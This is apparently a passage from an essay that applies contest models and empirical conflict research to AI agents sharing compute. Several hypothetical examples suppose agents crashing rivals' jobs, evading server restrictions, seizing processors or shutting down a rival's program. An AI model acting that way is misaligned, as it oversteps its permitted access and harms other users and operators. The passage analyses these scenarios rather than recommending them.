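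Side 1 receives p<sub>1</sub>I. An extra unit of fighting raises its share by mp<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub>/F<sub>1</sub> but removes one unit from the pool, of which side 1 would have received p<sub>1</sub>. At the best level of effort, the gain equals the loss:

(mp<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub>/F<sub>1</sub>)I = p<sub>1</sub>, which gives F<sub>1</sub> = mp<sub>2</sub>I.

By the same reasoning, F<sub>2</sub> = mp<sub>1</sub>I. If side 1 fought harder than side 2, it would have the larger share, but the equations would then require it to make the smaller effort. Both can hold only if the efforts are equal. Each side therefore receives half of the pool, and each spends

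F = m(R<sub>1</sub> + R<sub>2</sub>)/(2(1 + m)).

Suppose m = 1, and one agent has 60 units of compute while the other has 40. Each spends 25 on fighting. The richer agent has 35 left for production and the poorer has 15, so the pool contains 50 and each receives 25, even though the richer agent began with one and a half times as much compute.

Hirshleifer called this tendency the paradox of power. The poorer agent has put 62.5% of its resources into fighting, and the richer 42%. An extra unit of fighting brings each agent the same gain, since they compete for the same pool, and reduces output by the same amount. Neither effect depends on how much the agent began with, provided it has enough resources for the effort.

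The poorer agent gains only relative to the richer one. If each agent could keep what it produced, neither would need to fight, and the richer would end up with 60 and the poorer with 40, instead of 25 each.

#### More resources for everyone

The two sides together spend a share m/(1 + m) of their resources on fighting. With m = 1, that is half, whether they have 100 units between them or 100,000. If the two agents had 120 and 80 units instead of 60 and 40, each would spend 50 on fighting and receive 50. A general rise in productivity would not change their behaviour either, because it would raise the gain from fighting and the value of the lost output by the same factor. In this model, abundance makes both sides richer without changing how much they cooperate.

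The result is different if only one side becomes more productive. Suppose m = 1 and both agents have 50 units. At first, each unit of productive effort yields one unit of output, and each agent ends up with 25. Then one agent learns to produce four units of output from each unit of effort. It now gives up four units of output for each unit of effort it puts into fighting, while its rival gives up only one. Garfinkel and Skaperdas's formulas imply that the productive agent cuts its fighting effort from 25 to about 21, while its rival increases its own from 25 to about 42. The productive agent creates 117 of the 125 units in the pool but gets only a third of the pool, about 42 units. Its rival gets the other 83.

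In this example, the more productive agent still gains from its improvement, though much less than its rival does. *Anarchy* (Skaperdas 2005) describes research by Francisco Gonzalez on when a party would refuse a better technology, even if it were free, because adopting it would put them at a disadvantage.

#### A prize from outside

The paradox can also arise when the prize comes from outside. *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, a set of lecture notes, models two nations fighting over an outside resource, with m = 1. Each nation spends a quarter of the prize's value on the fight, regardless of its own wealth, as long as it can afford to. Both gain the same amount because neither uses its remaining wealth in the contest.

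Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the poorer side has only 10 units to spend. It would spend 25 if it could, so it spends all 10. The richer side then spends about 22 and wins 68% of the time. After subtracting what each side spent, the richer side gains 47 on average and the poorer side 22. If each side has less than a quarter of the prize, both spend everything they have, and their gains are proportional to their wealth.

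Wealth therefore starts to matter once the prize is worth more than four times what the poorer side owns. Two agents with unequal budgets might compete as equals for an hour on a processor, but if the prize were a month on a large cluster, only the richer one could make the full effort. If both budgets grew and the prize stayed the same, wealth would matter less, and each side would spend a smaller fraction of its budget on fighting.

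### When the richer side pulls ahead

When the parties produce the prize themselves, equality lasts only as long as the poorer side can match the richer side's effort. By the formula for F, the richer side can have at most (2 + m)/m times the poorer side's resources for this to hold. With m = 1, this limit is 3.

Suppose one agent has 80 units and the other 20, again with m = 1. For their efforts to match, each would have to spend 25 on fighting, but the poorer agent has only 20 and spends all of it. The richer agent does best by spending about 24.7, which gives it 55% of the pool. It started with 80% of the resources, so the gap has narrowed considerably. Garfinkel and Skaperdas report that Hirshleifer called this the weak form of the paradox and the case where the two sides end up equal the strong form.

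The table shows what happens as the contest becomes more decisive.

| Decisiveness m | Wealth ratio up to which both get the same | Final incomes, starting from 60 and 40 | Final incomes, starting from 80 and 20 | Richer side's share, starting from 80 and 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 25 and 25 | 30.6 and 24.7 | 55% |
| 2 | 2 | 16.7 and 16.7 | 34.6 and 15.1 | 70% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 10 and 10 | 41.8 and 7.6 | 85% |

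When the agents start with 60 and 40, greater decisiveness makes both poorer because they waste more on fighting. When they start with 80 and 20, the richer agent gains from greater decisiveness and the poorer one loses. With these holdings, the paradox disappears at an m of about 3.2, and at m = 4 the richer agent ends up with a larger share than it started with.

Many models exclude that range. Skaperdas and Vaidya explain that economists typically assume m is at most 1 to ensure that an equilibrium in fixed efforts exists. The assumption also makes the paradox more likely to hold, and whether it suits AI agents depends on the contest. It would fail if the processor went to whichever agent had sent the most requests in the past minute, instead of to the next request that arrived, because a small lead would then win every time.

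Even at low decisiveness, the strong form depends on simplifying assumptions. Skaperdas notes that greater initial resources generally bring more power if the parties dislike risk, or if they produce different things that are more useful in combination. In the simplest model, the usefulness of an agent's output doesn't depend on what the other agent produces. If one agent instead prepared data and the other trained models on it, the strong form might not hold.

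### Armed but not fighting

In these models, the parties can put effort into conflict and still settle without an open fight. Skaperdas describes two countries that first choose how much to spend on arms and then negotiate over how to divide their output, with war as the alternative. Both usually have good reasons to settle. War destroys some of what they are fighting over, its outcome is uncertain, and it may leave the winner with a poor mix of goods, such as a lot of land and too few people to work it.

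The agents with 60 and 40 units have each spent 25 on fighting capacity, and the pool contains 50. If an open fight would destroy a fifth of the pool, each could expect 20 from fighting but 25 from an equal split, so both prefer to split it. Yet they have already spent half of their combined resources, and neither could have disarmed without weakening its position in the negotiations.

Counting fights would therefore show perfect cooperation even when the agents had wasted half their resources. For example, agents on a server might never crash each other's jobs but still spend much of their compute on monitoring, repeated requests and holding processors they are not using.

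The destruction a fight causes may depend on how heavily both sides have armed. *The Costs of Conflict*, by Smith, Houser and colleagues, compares a model with this dependence to one without it. It finds that cooperation is more likely when destruction depends on arming, because conflict is then more damaging.

### Experiments with people

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the paradox of power in 24 experiments with 279 participants. Two players each divided an endowment between production and fighting, and the ratio form determined each player's share of the total output. As Abbink recounts, the 12 treatments varied the initial endowments from equal to very unequal and set m at either 1 or 4. Players kept the same partner throughout in some treatments and changed partners in others.

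The results broadly matched the model. Players fought harder when m was high, and the poorer players caught up in the treatments where the model predicted they would. The main discrepancy was that poorer players didn't put everything into fighting when the model predicted they would. Abbink points out that a player who is predicted to put in everything can only err by putting in less, so any mistake would look like restraint.

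Durham and colleagues found that behaviour was much closer to the Nash equilibrium than to full cooperation, in which both players would have kept fighting to a minimum. Behaviour shifted somewhat towards cooperation, more so with fixed partners and in the sixteenth round, when players had plenty of experience. The researchers took this as a sign that some pairs were learning to cooperate.

*On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict* (Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues, 2013) suggests that lasting peace was rare in the earlier experiments partly because the design had no completely peaceful outcome. In their version, two players who both spent nothing on conflict kept what they had. If either spent anything, a lottery based on their spending picked a winner, who decided how much of the loser's output to take. The model predicted that players would spend half of their endowments on conflict.

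In this version, 76 people played ten rounds with a fixed partner and ten with changing partners. Fixed partners spent considerably less on conflict because some pairs stopped fighting altogether, often after a period of heavy fighting. To stop fighting, players had to lower their defences first and take nothing from a partner they had just defeated.

The order of moves and the difference between attack and defence also matter. In another experiment from Abbink's survey, Carter and Anderton (2001) had one player invest in defending its output before the other decided how much to invest in attacking it. When attack was relatively ineffective, the model predicted that the defender would deter any attack. When attack was more effective, it predicted that the attacker would stop producing and put everything into attack. More than half of all choices matched these predictions exactly, rising to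 over two thirds in the final rounds. A ratio-form contest can therefore end without an attack if one side can prepare its defences first, although the defences still use up resources.

#### Larger budgets, same prize

None of these experiments isolated the effect of abundance. *The Effects of Conflict Budget on the Intensity of Conflict* (Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam, 2019) isolated it by changing how much people could spend while keeping the prize the same. Groups of three competed for 180 tokens over 25 rounds, and each person's chance of winning equalled their share of the total spending. In theory, each person should spend 40 tokens whenever their budget allows it.

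| Budget per round | Predicted spending | Average spending |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 40 | 46 |
| 180 | 40 | 70 |
| 540 | 40 | 46 |

Doubling the budget from 90 to 180 tokens raised spending by half, but tripling it to 540 brought spending back down. Baik and colleagues suspected that people with a lot of money cared less about winning more of it. To test this, they gave other participants a budget of 180 tokens plus a fixed payment that they could not spend on the contest. These participants spent less than those who had only the 180 tokens, and about as much as those with 540.

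A larger budget can thus increase fighting by giving the parties more to fight with, and reduce it by making the prize matter less to them. The first effect necessarily applies to AI agents, but the second may not, because an agent that always tries to finish as many jobs as possible values the next hour of compute as much after a thousand hours as after one.

### When the parties fight over the resources themselves

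In *The Paradox of Power*, each side's initial resources are safe, and the sides contest only the output. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer 1995) analyses contests over the resources themselves. Anarchy here means a system in which participants can seize and defend resources and no authority regulates them. Hirshleifer's examples include miners and claim jumpers in the California gold rush, gangs in Chicago during Prohibition, and male elephant seals that fight over females. Agents that share a server without a scheduler are in a similar position if they can take processors from each other.

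Hirshleifer argued that anarchy can be a stable order in which each participant divides its effort between using resources and fighting over them. This order lasts only if fighting is not too decisive and every participant's income stays above what it needs to survive.

#### Low decisiveness

When the parties fight over resources, the winner of one round has more to fight with in the next. Suppose two sides hold 60% and 40% of a resource, and each always devotes the same fraction of its holdings to fighting. In the ratio form, they divide the resource in the next round in the ratio (60/40)<sup>m</sup>.

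| | Start | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Larger side's share, m = 0.5** | 60% | 55% | 53% | 51% |
| **Larger side's share, m = 1** | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| **Larger side's share, m = 2** | 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% |

The advantage fades if m is below 1, but if m is above 1 it grows until one side owns almost everything. More resources cannot prevent this, because the odds depend only on the ratio of the two holdings. For AI agents, the outcome depends mainly on whether the compute an agent wins helps it win more. It does if the agent can use that compute to send more requests or find better ways past the server's restrictions, but not if each free hour goes to a single job and leaves the agent no better placed to win the next one.

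According to Hirshleifer, anarchy can break down into either a more organised system, such as a hierarchy, or "amorphy", in which nobody holds on to resources. His example of amorphy is fish in the open sea, which eat what they find as they move and don't defend territories, because their food doesn't stay in one place. Single hours on a shared processor are more like the fish's food than a territory, but an agent could hold and defend a long reservation on a cluster.

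#### Incomes above the minimum

The condition on incomes means that abundance can be stabilising. In the simplest model of production and fighting with m = 1, two equal sides each end up with a quarter of their combined resources. Suppose each needs 20 units to survive. With combined resources of 60, each gets only 15, and the arrangement cannot last. Growth to 100 would give each side 25 and make the arrangement viable, even though both would still spend half of their resources on fighting.

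Software has similar minimums, such as the memory a training job needs. When two agents divide a machine, both can carry on if each gets enough for its job, but if both shares are too small, neither can run its job.

#### Hausken's reply

Hausken (2006) objected in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* that Hirshleifer treats each side as a single actor. Most real contestants are groups, which have a collective action problem because each member uses its own resources to fight but the whole group shares the gains. Members therefore have a reason to leave the fighting to others. Once Hausken's model includes this problem, a mix of fighting and production remains stable even when m is above 1 and each member needs a high income.

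This stability becomes gradually easier to upset as fighting becomes more decisive or more costly, and when the groups differ in fighting ability or are equal in size. Greater decisiveness also reduces the number of groups that can coexist.

Hirshleifer's version fits a single company that directs a thousand agents towards one goal, because no agent has a reason to leave the fighting to the others. Hausken's version fits a team whose members each run their own agents and pay for the compute those agents use. If one member's agent fought other teams for processors, the whole team would gain, but only that member would pay for the compute.

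#### Anarchy in the laboratory

The anarchy experiments in Abbink's survey had very uneven results. Duffy and Kim (2005) put people in groups of ten and let each choose to be a producer or a predator. Most sessions moved towards the predicted mix, but in one the producers spent so little on defence that in some rounds everyone became a predator. Each version of the experiment had only three sessions, so it is hard to tell how often this would happen.

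Powell and Wilson (2008) set up a freer contest in which six people could invest in attack or defence and raid each other at any time. The groups kept between 14% and 71% of what they could have earned. Some learned to cooperate during the session, while others did worse over time. A follow-up experiment by Smith and others (2009) let participants communicate and pool their forces. This made no significant difference to how much they kept, although there were too few sessions to rule out an effect.

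## What abundance can mean, and when scarcity is the greater danger

Abundance has meant different things in the models and experiments. In Gibaud and Weibull's model, each opportunity became more valuable, while in Baik and colleagues' experiment, people had more to spend on a prize that stayed the same. The effect on cooperation depends on what increases, and in some models scarcity is the greater danger.

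### Five kinds of abundance

When v is below c, the Hawk rate is v/c, so extra resources affect cooperation only if they change v or c. The table lists five ways resources can increase, each with an example from the shared server.

| What increases | Example | Effect on the Hawk rate |
|---|---|---|
| Value of each opportunity | A free slot lasts two hours instead of one | Rises if c stays the same |
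| Frequency of opportunities | A slot comes free every hour instead of every day | None |
| Background income | Each agent also gets a small processor of its own | None |
| Supply relative to demand | The server gets more processors but no more agents | Falls if an extra hour is now worth less |
| Expected future resources | A new cluster will open next month | Depends on who will benefit from it |

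If opportunities come twice as often, each still presents the same choice, so the daily numbers of fights and peaceful encounters both double. With v = 2, c = 4 and δ = 0.1, average wealth doubles from 10 to 20. If each opportunity instead became twice as valuable, average wealth would fall to zero. Gibaud and Weibull add that wealth might grow without limit if it made opportunities more frequent and more valuable.

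The result for frequency assumes that every opportunity is a separate gain. But an agent with one job needs only one slot. If another slot will come free in ten minutes, winning this one only saves it a short wait, so more frequent opportunities reduce v.

If parties value gains and losses in proportion to their size, background income has no effect, because they receive it whether they fight, share or yield. The result changes if each doubling of wealth brings the same benefit, so that a unit matters more to the poor than to the rich. With v = 2 and c = 4, two parties with 5 units each would then play Hawk 19% of the time, compared with 35% if they had 10 units each and 48% if they had 100. The parties with 5 units are more careful because losing a fight would take 4 of them, so a guaranteed income would lead them to play Hawk more often.

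### Plentiful supply

More supply relative to demand can lower the Hawk rate because it makes each unit less valuable. *The role of markets and preferences on resource conflicts* (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2017) shows that this effect depends on whether the parties can sell the resource elsewhere. In the paper's model, each party divides its time between seizing a shared resource and producing something else, and they split the resource in proportion to the effort each puts into seizing it.

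If the parties can sell the resource at a fixed outside price, a larger amount is always worth more, so they fight harder for it. But if they have to use it themselves, each unit becomes less useful as the amount grows, so they may fight less.

For example, suppose two agents each have a project with two stages. The first stage runs on a shared processor, and an agent with r units of processor time finishes it in 1/r days. The second stage depends on the agent's own work, and y units of work finish it in 1/y days. Each agent wants to finish its project as soon as possible and has one unit of effort, which it can put into the second stage or into getting a larger share of the processor. The table compares this case with one in which the agents can sell processor time, and one unit of it always sells for as much as one unit of work.

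| Processor time available to the two agents | Effort spent on seizing it, if they can sell it | Effort spent on seizing it, if they need it for their projects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 1 | 25% | 38% |
| 2 | 50% | 27% |
| 4 | 100% | 17% |

In the last column, scarcity makes the agents fight harder because the first stage holds up the whole project. Once processor time is plentiful, the second stage takes up most of the time, so the agents gain more by putting their effort there. This result holds only if an agent can't easily replace processor time with its own work. If it could, a shortage would matter less, and the agents would again fight harder over a larger supply.

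In the Hawk-Dove game, an outside market can instead lower the Hawk rate if agents use it to buy compute. An agent that can rent an equivalent hour for a price p saves at most p by taking the contested one. If the hour is worth 3 to each agent and c is 4, the Hawk rate without a market is 75%. If the agents can rent an equivalent hour for 1, v falls to 1 and the Hawk rate falls to 25%.

### Scarcity and survival

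Hirshleifer wrote in 1995 that falling incomes would eventually leave people with "a choice between fighting and starving". Grossman and Mendoza (2002), in *Scarcity and Appropriative Competition*, point out that he did not model this choice, which is surprisingly hard to do. Scarcity makes people need resources more, but it also leaves less to seize. Under common assumptions the two effects cancel out, and in some models scarcity reduces conflict.

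Grossman and Mendoza solve the problem by making survival depend on consumption. In their model, a large population shares a pool of E units of resources per head, which people cannot store. Each person spends a fraction F of their time seizing resources and the rest on leisure, and receives a share of the pool in proportion to their effort. "Seizing" can mean anything from a peaceful scramble to a violent struggle.

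When everyone makes the same effort F, a little more effort brings in resources at a rate of E/F. These resources have two benefits. They make life more pleasant now, which is worth α/E per unit, where α is the weight people give to consumption. They also raise the chance of surviving to the next period, q(E). If one more unit raises this chance by q′(E), and surviving is worth S more than dying, the second benefit is q′(E)S per unit. People increase their effort until the two benefits together equal the value of the leisure they give up, γ:

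(E/F)(α/E + q′(E)S) = γ, which gives F = (α + q′(E)ES)/γ.

F can't exceed 1 because it is a share of time. If consumption had no effect on survival, q′(E) would be zero and F would equal α/γ whatever the supply.

The supply therefore matters only through the product q′(E)E. Halving E halves what a given effort brings in, but if it also more than doubles each unit's effect on survival, people fight harder. Grossman and Mendoza assume that it does, except when survival is already nearly certain.

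The table gives an example with α = 1, γ = 4 and a survival chance of 1 − 1/E, a simplified version of their assumption.

| Resources per head, E | Chance of surviving | Time spent on seizing if S = 2 | Time spent on seizing if S = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 38% | 56% | 88% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 75% | 38% | 50% |
| 8 | 88% | 31% | 38% |

A temporary shortage makes people spend more time seizing resources than a permanent one does. Suppose survival is worth 4 and resources drop from 8 to 2 for one period. People then spend 75% of their time seizing resources, up from 38%. A permanent shortage also makes later periods harder, so survival is worth less. If survival is worth only 2, the share of time rises only to 50%.

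Grossman and Mendoza leave out the risk of being killed in a fight, which they acknowledge would make people fight less. Their result also concerns people close to starvation, and they suggest that a model of a richer society might have to distinguish necessities from luxuries. An AI agent would be in a similar position to people close to starvation if its operator cancelled jobs that made too little progress and the agent took this into account when deciding whether to fight for more compute.

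Without a threat to survival, abundance can instead increase conflict. *A Dynamic Model of Conflict and Cooperation* (Eggert, Itaya and Mino, 2006) analyses a group whose members can either add to a common stock or try to seize a larger share of it. A larger stock makes seizing more rewarding, while the benefit of adding one more unit stays the same. In the model's main equilibrium, effort spent on seizing is therefore proportional to the stock.

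Suppose there are two members, the decisiveness of their contest is 0.5, the stock loses 10% of its value per year, and the members discount future benefits by 5% per year. By Eggert and colleagues' formula, each member spends 30% of its time on seizing when the stock is 4 and 60% when it is 8. At 8, the remaining work just replaces what the stock loses, so the stock stops growing. A group that starts with a small stock therefore spends more of its time on seizing as the stock grows, until the stock reaches 8.

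### Expecting abundance later

Grossman and Mendoza's formula also implies that good prospects can increase fighting now. People who expect to be better off later value survival more, so they fight harder for the resources that will keep them alive. The table shows this effect in the move from the S = 2 column to the S = 4 column.

The prospect of abundance can make people worse off overall. Suppose there are 1.6 units of resources per person and the value of survival rises from 2 to 4. Each person has a 37.5% chance of surviving, so the rise adds 0.75 to what they can expect from the future. But everyone now spends 88% of their time seizing resources, up from 56%, and the lost leisure is worth 1.25. Nobody gains resources from the extra effort, because everyone else has increased their effort too.

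Grossman and Mendoza call this the "paradox of anticipated abundance". It occurs only when resources are currently very scarce. In the example, better prospects make people better off overall once there are more than 2 units per head. The paradox disappears if abundance is permanent and already present.

The same mechanism can work without a threat of death. Eggert and colleagues describe a two-period model by Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996) in which whoever gains more in the first period has more resources in the second. The parties fight harder in the first period because winning also improves their position later.

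In the Hawk-Dove game, future abundance can raise both v and c. If v = 2 and c = 4, the Hawk rate is 50%. Suppose a future opportunity worth 10 will be open to only some of the parties. Taking all of today's opportunity raises a party's chance of access by 10 percentage points, taking half raises it by 5, and losing a fight lowers it by 10. Then v rises to 3, c rises to 5, and the Hawk rate rises to 60%. If losing a fight instead lowers the chance by 40 points, c rises to 8 and the Hawk rate falls to 38%. Expected abundance therefore increases fighting if it mainly adds to the value of taking today's opportunity, and reduces fighting if it mainly adds to the harm from losing a fight.

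### When fighting takes resources

Scarcity can also reduce conflict by leaving aggressors without the means to fight. Requejo and Camacho (2013) show this in *Scarcity may promote cooperation in populations of simple agents*, which models organisms that have no memory and can't recognise each other. Each organism holds either one unit of resources or none. All receive units from the environment at the same rate, and an organism that already holds a unit splits in two when it receives another. Random deaths keep the population at a constant size.

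Some of the organisms are attackers. The others, which Requejo and Camacho call cooperators, never attack. An attacker can attack only while it holds a unit. It picks targets at random and takes their unit if they have one. In each attack, it loses its own unit with probability q.

Cooperators die out when resources are abundant but survive alongside attackers when resources are scarce enough, although they never take over completely. The outcome depends on the ratio of how often attackers strike to how often organisms receive resources. With q = 0.5, cooperators survive if this ratio is above 7.58. If attackers strike ten times a day, each organism must receive fewer than about 1.3 units a day for cooperators to survive. For other values of q, the critical ratio is roughly 1/q³. When attacks use few resources, with q = 0.2, it is about 125, so organisms that face ten strikes a day must receive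 fewer than 0.08 units a day.

Scarcity protects cooperators by reducing the number of attackers that hold a unit and can strike. Attackers also rob each other, which leaves still more of them unable to strike. Scarcity does not make cooperators less rewarding to attack, since Requejo and Camacho show that the average reward from attacking one depends only on q.

The claim that background income has no effect does not hold in this model. In the Hawk-Dove game anyone can play Hawk, however poor, but in this model an organism needs resources to attack, and a higher income supplies them. The result also requires a constant population size. In Requejo and Camacho's earlier models, scarcer resources reduced the number of organisms but did not change the proportion of cooperators.

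A shortage of compute could stop an AI agent from attacking a rival with thousands of requests, since those use compute, but not from shutting down the rival's program with a single command.

### Oil and coffee in Colombia

Economists who study civil wars distinguish two effects of higher incomes. The seizure effect, which they also call rapacity, is that more people try to take wealth when there is more to take. The opportunity-cost effect is that people give up more by fighting when ordinary work pays better.

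A rise in a country's income can have both effects. Dube and Vargas (2008), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, use a model by Ernesto and Pedro Dal Bó to predict which is stronger. Workers choose between a legal job and an armed group, which takes a share of all profits and wages. Growing coffee requires many workers, so a higher coffee price raises wages by a larger percentage than it raises total income. Armed groups then have more to take, but joining one becomes less attractive compared with a job. Producing oil requires mostly machinery and few workers, so a higher oil price raises profits but not wages, and joining an armed group becomes more attractive.

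A similar distinction applies in the Hawk-Dove game if a party has to give up paid work to play Hawk, whether or not a fight follows. If the lost pay is a, the Hawk rate becomes (v − 2a)/c. With v = 2, c = 4 and a = 0.5, the rate is 25%. An oil boom that raises v to 3 and leaves a unchanged increases the rate to 50%. A coffee boom that raises v to 2.5 and doubles a to 1 reduces it to 12.5%.

Dube and Vargas tested the prediction in Colombia, where left-wing guerrillas, right-wing paramilitaries and the government were fighting a civil war. They used data on attacks, clashes and casualties in about 900 municipalities from 1988 to 2005. World coffee and oil prices change for reasons that have little to do with fighting in any one municipality, so Dube and Vargas compared how violence changed as prices changed in places that produced a lot of coffee or oil with how it changed elsewhere.

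| | Price change | Additional change in violence |
|---|---|---|
| **Coffee, 1997–2003** | −68% | In the average coffee municipality: guerrilla attacks +4%, paramilitary attacks +7%, clashes +8%, casualties +6% |
| **Oil, 1998–2005** | +137% | Paramilitary attacks +13% in the average oil-producing municipality, +27% in the average municipality with a pipeline |

Other data supported both explanations. Wages fell in coffee areas when the coffee price dropped. In oil areas, local governments collected more revenue when the oil price rose, and armed groups often took some of it. In one case, the mayors of six oil towns gave a paramilitary group control of more than half their budgets. Paramilitaries also drilled into pipelines and sold the stolen oil.

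Dube and Vargas checked whether coffee farmers switching to coca, the plant used to make cocaine, had caused the violence. Satellite images showed no additional coca planting in coffee areas as a result of the price drop. The pattern also held for commodities other than coffee and oil. Higher prices for sugar, bananas, palm and tobacco went with less violence, and higher prices for coal and gold went with more.

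The effects in coffee areas were modest, since the price fell by more than two thirds while violence rose by less than a tenth. The study supports the direction of change the models predict, but does not suggest that prices were the main cause of the war.

### The resource curse

Other studies have found similar patterns in many countries. Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2021), in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, combined 46 natural experiments, which estimate how prices affect conflict by using price changes that had outside causes. On average, higher commodity prices made no difference to conflict, but higher prices for labour-intensive farm products reduced it and higher oil prices increased it.

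Higher prices for minerals that people can dig up and steal with simple tools also increased conflict. This kind of mining employs many people, so the opportunity-cost effect alone would predict less conflict. How easily armed groups can seize a resource seems to matter as well. Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, cites Andersen and colleagues, who studied 132 countries and found that higher oil prices intensified conflict in countries whose oil was mostly on land, but reduced it in countries whose oil was mostly offshore, where armed groups can't easily reach it.

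An apparent exception is that earlier research found little evidence that farm prices affect the outbreak of full-scale civil wars, those with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year. In his own study, Ciccone traces this to how researchers measured prices. Some used price indexes that weighted each product by its recent share of a country's exports. If unrest before a war disrupts the coffee harvest, coffee's weight falls, and the index changes even if no price has.

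Using fixed weights and data on 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007, Ciccone found that a typical rise in farm prices (one standard deviation) reduced the risk of a civil war starting by about 30%. With changing weights, the estimated effect was usually less than half as large and not statistically significant.

According to Gibaud and Weibull, the resource curse originally meant slow growth, and the evidence for it comes from studies in the 1990s that found a negative correlation between natural resources and growth, even after allowing for other differences. The pattern has many exceptions. Richard Auty, cited by Eggert and colleagues, lists Norway, Botswana, Malaysia, Australia and Canada among the countries that seem to have used their resources well, and Nigeria, Mexico and Venezuela among those that seem to have wasted much of theirs.

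This evidence only weakly supports Gibaud and Weibull's explanation of the curse. A simple negative correlation does not test the rise, fall and recovery in wealth that their model predicts. The correlation could also arise without any conflict, for instance if a resource boom drew workers away from industries that grow faster. The conflict studies provide better evidence on causes, and they support the narrower claim that a richer prize increases fighting when it is easy to seize and the cost of fighting doesn't rise with the prize's value.

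### Scarcity and spite in Namibia

Price studies can't separate scarcity from everything else that changes when incomes fall. *Resource scarcity, spite and cooperation* (Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann, 2013) reports experiments with 120 livestock farmers in southern Namibia. Half lived where the land produced less than 100 kilograms of plant matter per hectare, and half where it produced 400 to 800. All belonged to the same ethnic group and spoke the same language. The difference in grazing came from the soil, and people rarely moved between areas, so the farmers' behaviour was unlikely to have caused it.

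In the first experiment, each farmer received 10 Namibian dollars and could spend one dollar to destroy five of an anonymous partner's, with no material benefit to themselves. In the area with poor grazing, 24 of 60 people (40%) chose to do so, compared with 14 of 60 (23%) in the other area. The difference was just large enough to be statistically significant in a one-sided test.

Fear of the other person explains part of the destruction. Of the farmers who expected their partner to destroy their money, 81% destroyed their partner's money. But even among farmers who expected no harm, more destroyed money where grazing was poor (22%) than where it was better (7%).

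In the second experiment, which measured cooperation, farmers in groups of three could put money into a common project that returned half of each contribution to every member. A contributor lost half of each dollar, but the group gained. Farmers in the area with poor grazing contributed 47% of their money and those in the other area 45%, which is not a significant difference. Long-term scarcity seems to have made people more willing to harm others without making them less willing to cooperate when everyone could gain.

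Neither experiment is a Hawk-Dove game, because destroying money gained the farmers nothing and nobody could seize the common project. Experiments in which people take from a shared resource are closer to one, but their results conflict. Prediger and colleagues cite two examples. In Osés-Eraso and Viladrich-Grau (2007), students took less when the resource was scarce. In Blanco and colleagues (2012), Colombian water users became less cooperative after a severe shortage.

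### More compute

"More compute" can mean any of the five kinds of abundance. The models make different predictions for cheaper chips, larger budgets and expected growth.

**Cheaper chips** can increase supply relative to demand. Suppose two agents compete for an hour on a processor, and each could rent an equivalent hour for $2. The hour's value, v, is then $2. If the loser of a fight has to redo two hours of work, the cost of losing, c, is $4 and the Hawk rate (v/c) is 50%. When the rental price halves, v falls to $1 and c falls to $2, so the Hawk rate stays at 50%. Cheaper compute reduces fighting only if c includes something that doesn't get cheaper. Suppose instead that the loser has to redo one hour of work and also causes a delay that costs its user $2. Halving the rental price then lowers c only from $4 to $3, and the Hawk rate drops to 33%.

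This assumes that the number of jobs stays the same. If lower prices attract enough new jobs, demand for each free hour may be as high as before. Faster chips raise both the value of an hour and the amount of work a crash destroys, so the Hawk rate may not change much.

**Larger budgets** for each task work like background income if an agent can spend them only on its own processor time, and in the basic model they then have no effect on the Hawk rate. They reduce fighting if they let an agent rent an hour it would otherwise have fought for. They increase fighting if the agent can use the extra compute to fight, as in Requejo and Camacho's model. If a user provides more compute because the task has become more important, the contested hour is also worth more.

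Very small budgets carry the risk that Grossman and Mendoza describe, because an agent whose task will fail without one more hour of compute is like Grafen's desperado.

**Expected growth** in compute can affect behaviour before any new chips arrive. Suppose an operator announces that a new cluster will open next month. If it plans to give the most processor time to the agents that achieve the best results this month, an hour of processor time today also helps an agent get more time on the new cluster, so fighting should increase. If it plans to exclude agents that have crashed other agents' jobs, an agent that plays Hawk also risks losing access to the new cluster, so fighting should decrease. If every agent will get the same share whatever it does now, an agent whose job is not urgent can wait.

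## When wealth itself decides who wins

In Hirshleifer's contests, the parties improve their chances by spending effort, which leaves them with less, but some kinds of wealth help in a fight without being spent. A large animal is just as large after chasing off a rival, and an agent with high priority on a server keeps that priority after its job displaces another. Gibaud and Weibull add this kind of advantage to the Hawk-Dove game. Sharing still disappears as opportunities become more valuable, but at first the poorer party gives way instead of fighting.

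### The wealth gap that settles a contest

The extension uses the difference form, with wealth in place of effort. If the parties own w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub>, party 1 wins a fight with probability

f = 1/(1 + exp(λ(w<sub>2</sub> − w<sub>1</sub>))).

If the decisiveness λ is zero, wealth has no effect and each side wins half the time, as in the baseline model. If λ is 0.1, a side that is 10 units wealthier wins 73% of the time. Biologists use the same formula with strength in place of wealth. For example, *Heuristics facilitates the evolution of transitive inference and social hierarchy* (2021) applies it to Hawk-Dove contests between animals that differ in fighting ability.

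Suppose each party can see how much the other owns. Against a Dove, Hawk always pays better. Against a Hawk, it pays only if the expected gain from a fight, fv, exceeds the expected loss, (1 − f)c. The odds of winning, f/(1 − f), must therefore be better than c/v. Under the formula, these odds equal exp(λ × lead), so a party should play Hawk whatever the other does if its lead is greater than

(1/λ) ln(c/v),

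where ln is the natural logarithm. When v is below c, only the richer party can meet this condition. If it does, the poorer party's best reply is Dove, and the only equilibrium is that the richer takes everything.

With λ = 0.1, v = 2 and c = 4, the required lead is 6.9 units. If one agent has a budget of 40 and the other 30, the richer agent would gain 0.4 on average from a fight and the poorer one would lose 2.4, so the poorer one yields. If the budgets are 35 and 30, the richer agent would win only 62% of fights and lose 0.3 on average, so neither agent wants to fight a determined opponent.

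For gaps this small, there are three equilibria: the richer agent takes everything, the poorer agent takes everything, or both choose at random. The agents ever share only in the random equilibrium, where, oddly, the poorer agent plays Hawk more often. With budgets of 35 and 30, the poorer agent plays Hawk 79% of the time and the richer 37%, because each agent's probability of playing Hawk has to keep the other indifferent between its options. They share in 13% of encounters and fight in 29%.

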